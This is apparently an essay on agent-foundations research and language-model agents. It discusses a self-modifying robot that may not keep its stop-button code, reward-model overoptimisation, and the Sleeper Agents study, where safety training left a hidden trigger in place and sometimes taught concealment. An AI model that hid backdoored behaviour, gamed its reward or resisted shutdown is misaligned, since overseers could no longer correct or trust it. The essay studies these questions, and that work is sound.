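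Suppose the robot cook has a stop button. If its owner is the only one who can change its program, she can test the button and expect it to keep working. If the robot can rewrite its own program, she also has to know whether it would keep the code that makes it stop. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore much stronger for machines that can modify themselves.

### Research without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, published in August 2025, Altair explains why he reads mathematics and tries to prove theorems instead of running experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and creating one to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks current AI models don't display what he wants to explain, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it well enough. He compares his work to computer science, where people worked out much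 of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

One reader of the essay replied that for every mathematical model that captures something complicated, there are vastly more that look just as elegant but don't, and only observation can tell them apart. The reader suggested that researchers could test their ideas on people and existing AI models. The reader doubted that a theory of agency with no implications for either would fit the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. The reader also suspected that computation was unusually easy to formalise, which would make it a poor guide to how well agency can be formalised.

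Other readers questioned Altair's claim that Alan Turing developed his theory of computation so that people could build better computers. They pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics and that its practical uses came later. Altair therefore can't cite it as a precedent for doing mathematics with an engineering goal in mind, but it is an even clearer example of a useful theory that didn't come from experiments. Another reader offered Galileo's and Einstein's thought experiments as further examples. The critic replied that scientists came to rely on those ideas only after checking them against observations.

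Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns such high energies. Altair objected that he wants to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he isn't studying idealised superintelligent machines. That aim fits awkwardly with his claim that experiments on current models wouldn't help him, but he seems to mean that experiments will be useful once he has a theory to test. After more than three years of work he didn't have one, and he said it might take a few more years.

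Wyeth thinks of language models as approximating Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of forecasting. He therefore expected them to predict sequences that random programs generate reasonably well, even without extra training for the task. Apparently they do, though he describes the evidence as very loose. Even if it holds up, it supports only the idea that we can learn something about real machines from theory. It doesn't show that we can do so from *decision* theory, because it concerns how these systems predict.

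### What language-model agents show

A language model learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further and connect it to tools so that it can act. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

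Nobody has to solve embedded decision theory to build a capable agent. One machine-learning researcher had expected this, arguing that updateless decision theory and logical induction don't help anyone understand AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Others replied that older work on probability, games and causal decision theory had helped people build such programs. That work also helped people build language models, since part of their training rewards them for answers that score well on average. Their developers used ideas from decision theory without having a theory of embedded agents.

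They also found a way to proceed without stating everything they wanted. In one common method, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without this training. A designer can therefore improve an agent by recognising good behaviour when she sees it. But the learned scores are only a stand-in for what people want. Other research from 2022 found that when training pushes too hard for high scores, the answers improve at first and then get worse, as measured by a more trustworthy standard.

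It isn't obvious that these systems count as embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant's four features apply to them in some settings more than others.

| Feature | During one conversation | Over months of use |
|---|---|---|
| No well-defined inputs and outputs | Text goes in, and text or commands come out | Answers affect what people do, and some conversations become training data |
| Smaller than its world | Its world is roughly the text it has in front of it | Its world includes everyone who uses it |
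| Can reason about itself and improve itself | It knows some facts about itself, but its parameters stay fixed | People can use it to help build its successor |
| Made of the same kind of parts as its world | This rarely matters | It uses chips and electricity that other systems need |

The dualistic picture is a reasonable simplification for a single conversation, but it becomes less accurate as the systems affect more of the world and as more of those effects reach the next round of training.

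This affects what engineers can guarantee. Suppose the robot cook uses a neural network to grade eggs, and its designer wants it to list possible grades for each egg, with the right one included at least nine times in ten. She takes 99 eggs whose grades she knows and records the score the network gives each egg's right grade. She ranks those scores from best to worst and uses the 90th as a cut-off. For each new egg, the robot lists every grade that scores at least as well as the cut-off. If the new egg comes from the same supply as the others, the score of its right grade is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. The right grade will therefore be on the list at least 90 per cent of the time.

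Statisticians call this conformal prediction. It works however the network arrives at its scores, so the designer doesn't have to know what the network believes or how it makes decisions. But the guarantee holds only on average. If four eggs in five are white, the robot could be right about every white egg and only half of the brown ones. The guarantee also requires the new eggs to be like the old ones. If farmers learn which eggs the robot tends to accept and send it different ones, the guarantee no longer holds. An embedded agent that affects its own future inputs will often cause this problem.

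Testing has limits too, because engineers can try only a finite number of situations. In the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024, researchers implanted a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour in a language model. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes taught the model to hide it better. A reader of Wyeth's post contrasted language-model agents with nuclear power stations. Engineers can calculate how much energy and radiation a power station will produce, and plan for the ways it could fail, before anyone builds it, but nobody can do the same for a language-model agent.

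The lack of a formal decision theory may not be the cause of this. An agent with a precise rule for choosing can still have false beliefs about the world, and Wyeth notes that even approximations of AIXI become hard to understand as they run. To provide guarantees, a theory would have to describe a system that is practical to run, and engineers would need a way to check that the real system matched the description. Work on embedded agents has not yet produced such a theory for anything like a language-model agent.

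The success of these agents makes it harder to assume that powerful AI will have to wait for the theory. If people can build powerful AI without the theory but can't make it safe, leaving the theory until later is dangerous. The machine-learning researcher accepted this but thought that ordinary methods would be enough for the first powerful systems, which could then help people develop the theory before anyone built much stronger ones. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a post from June 2026, favors regulation that prevents superintelligence at least until there are strong guarantees of its safety. Without such regulation, the post expects practical safety techniques only to contribute to bad outcomes, and so considers it sensible to work on theory.

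### Evidence that could change their minds

The machine-learning researcher claimed that research on embedded agency wouldn't help people understand the first powerful AI systems, and gave a clear test of this. The claim would be false if the research succeeded and significantly influenced those systems. The capable agents that now exist support the claim only if they count as powerful in the intended sense, but the researcher didn't define "powerful".

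The same agents are weak evidence against MIRI's position, because MIRI never denied that trial and error could produce capable systems. MIRI would have more reason to reconsider if engineers could, without a better theory of counterfactuals, reliably predict what a new system would do in situations unlike any they had tested, and find and fix the causes of its failures. For example, they might correctly predict whether two copies of a new agent would cooperate before letting them interact.

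Altair expects to check his theory against reality once it makes strong claims. His critic wants to know which parts of human thinking a theory of agents describes well and which it doesn't. If Altair could answer that and then make correct, surprising predictions about AI models, the critic would have to concede a good deal. Altair would have to concede if the predictions failed. But he hasn't said when he expects to have predictions to test, so a few more years without them wouldn't prove him wrong.

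Wyeth would presumably change his mind if somebody found an elegant theory of limited agents that also helped people design them. It's harder to say what would change Ngo's mind, because even if a long search found no such theory, one might still exist. The best evidence against Ngo's view would be proofs that different kinds of limited agent need different methods and that there is no efficient way to find the right one in general.
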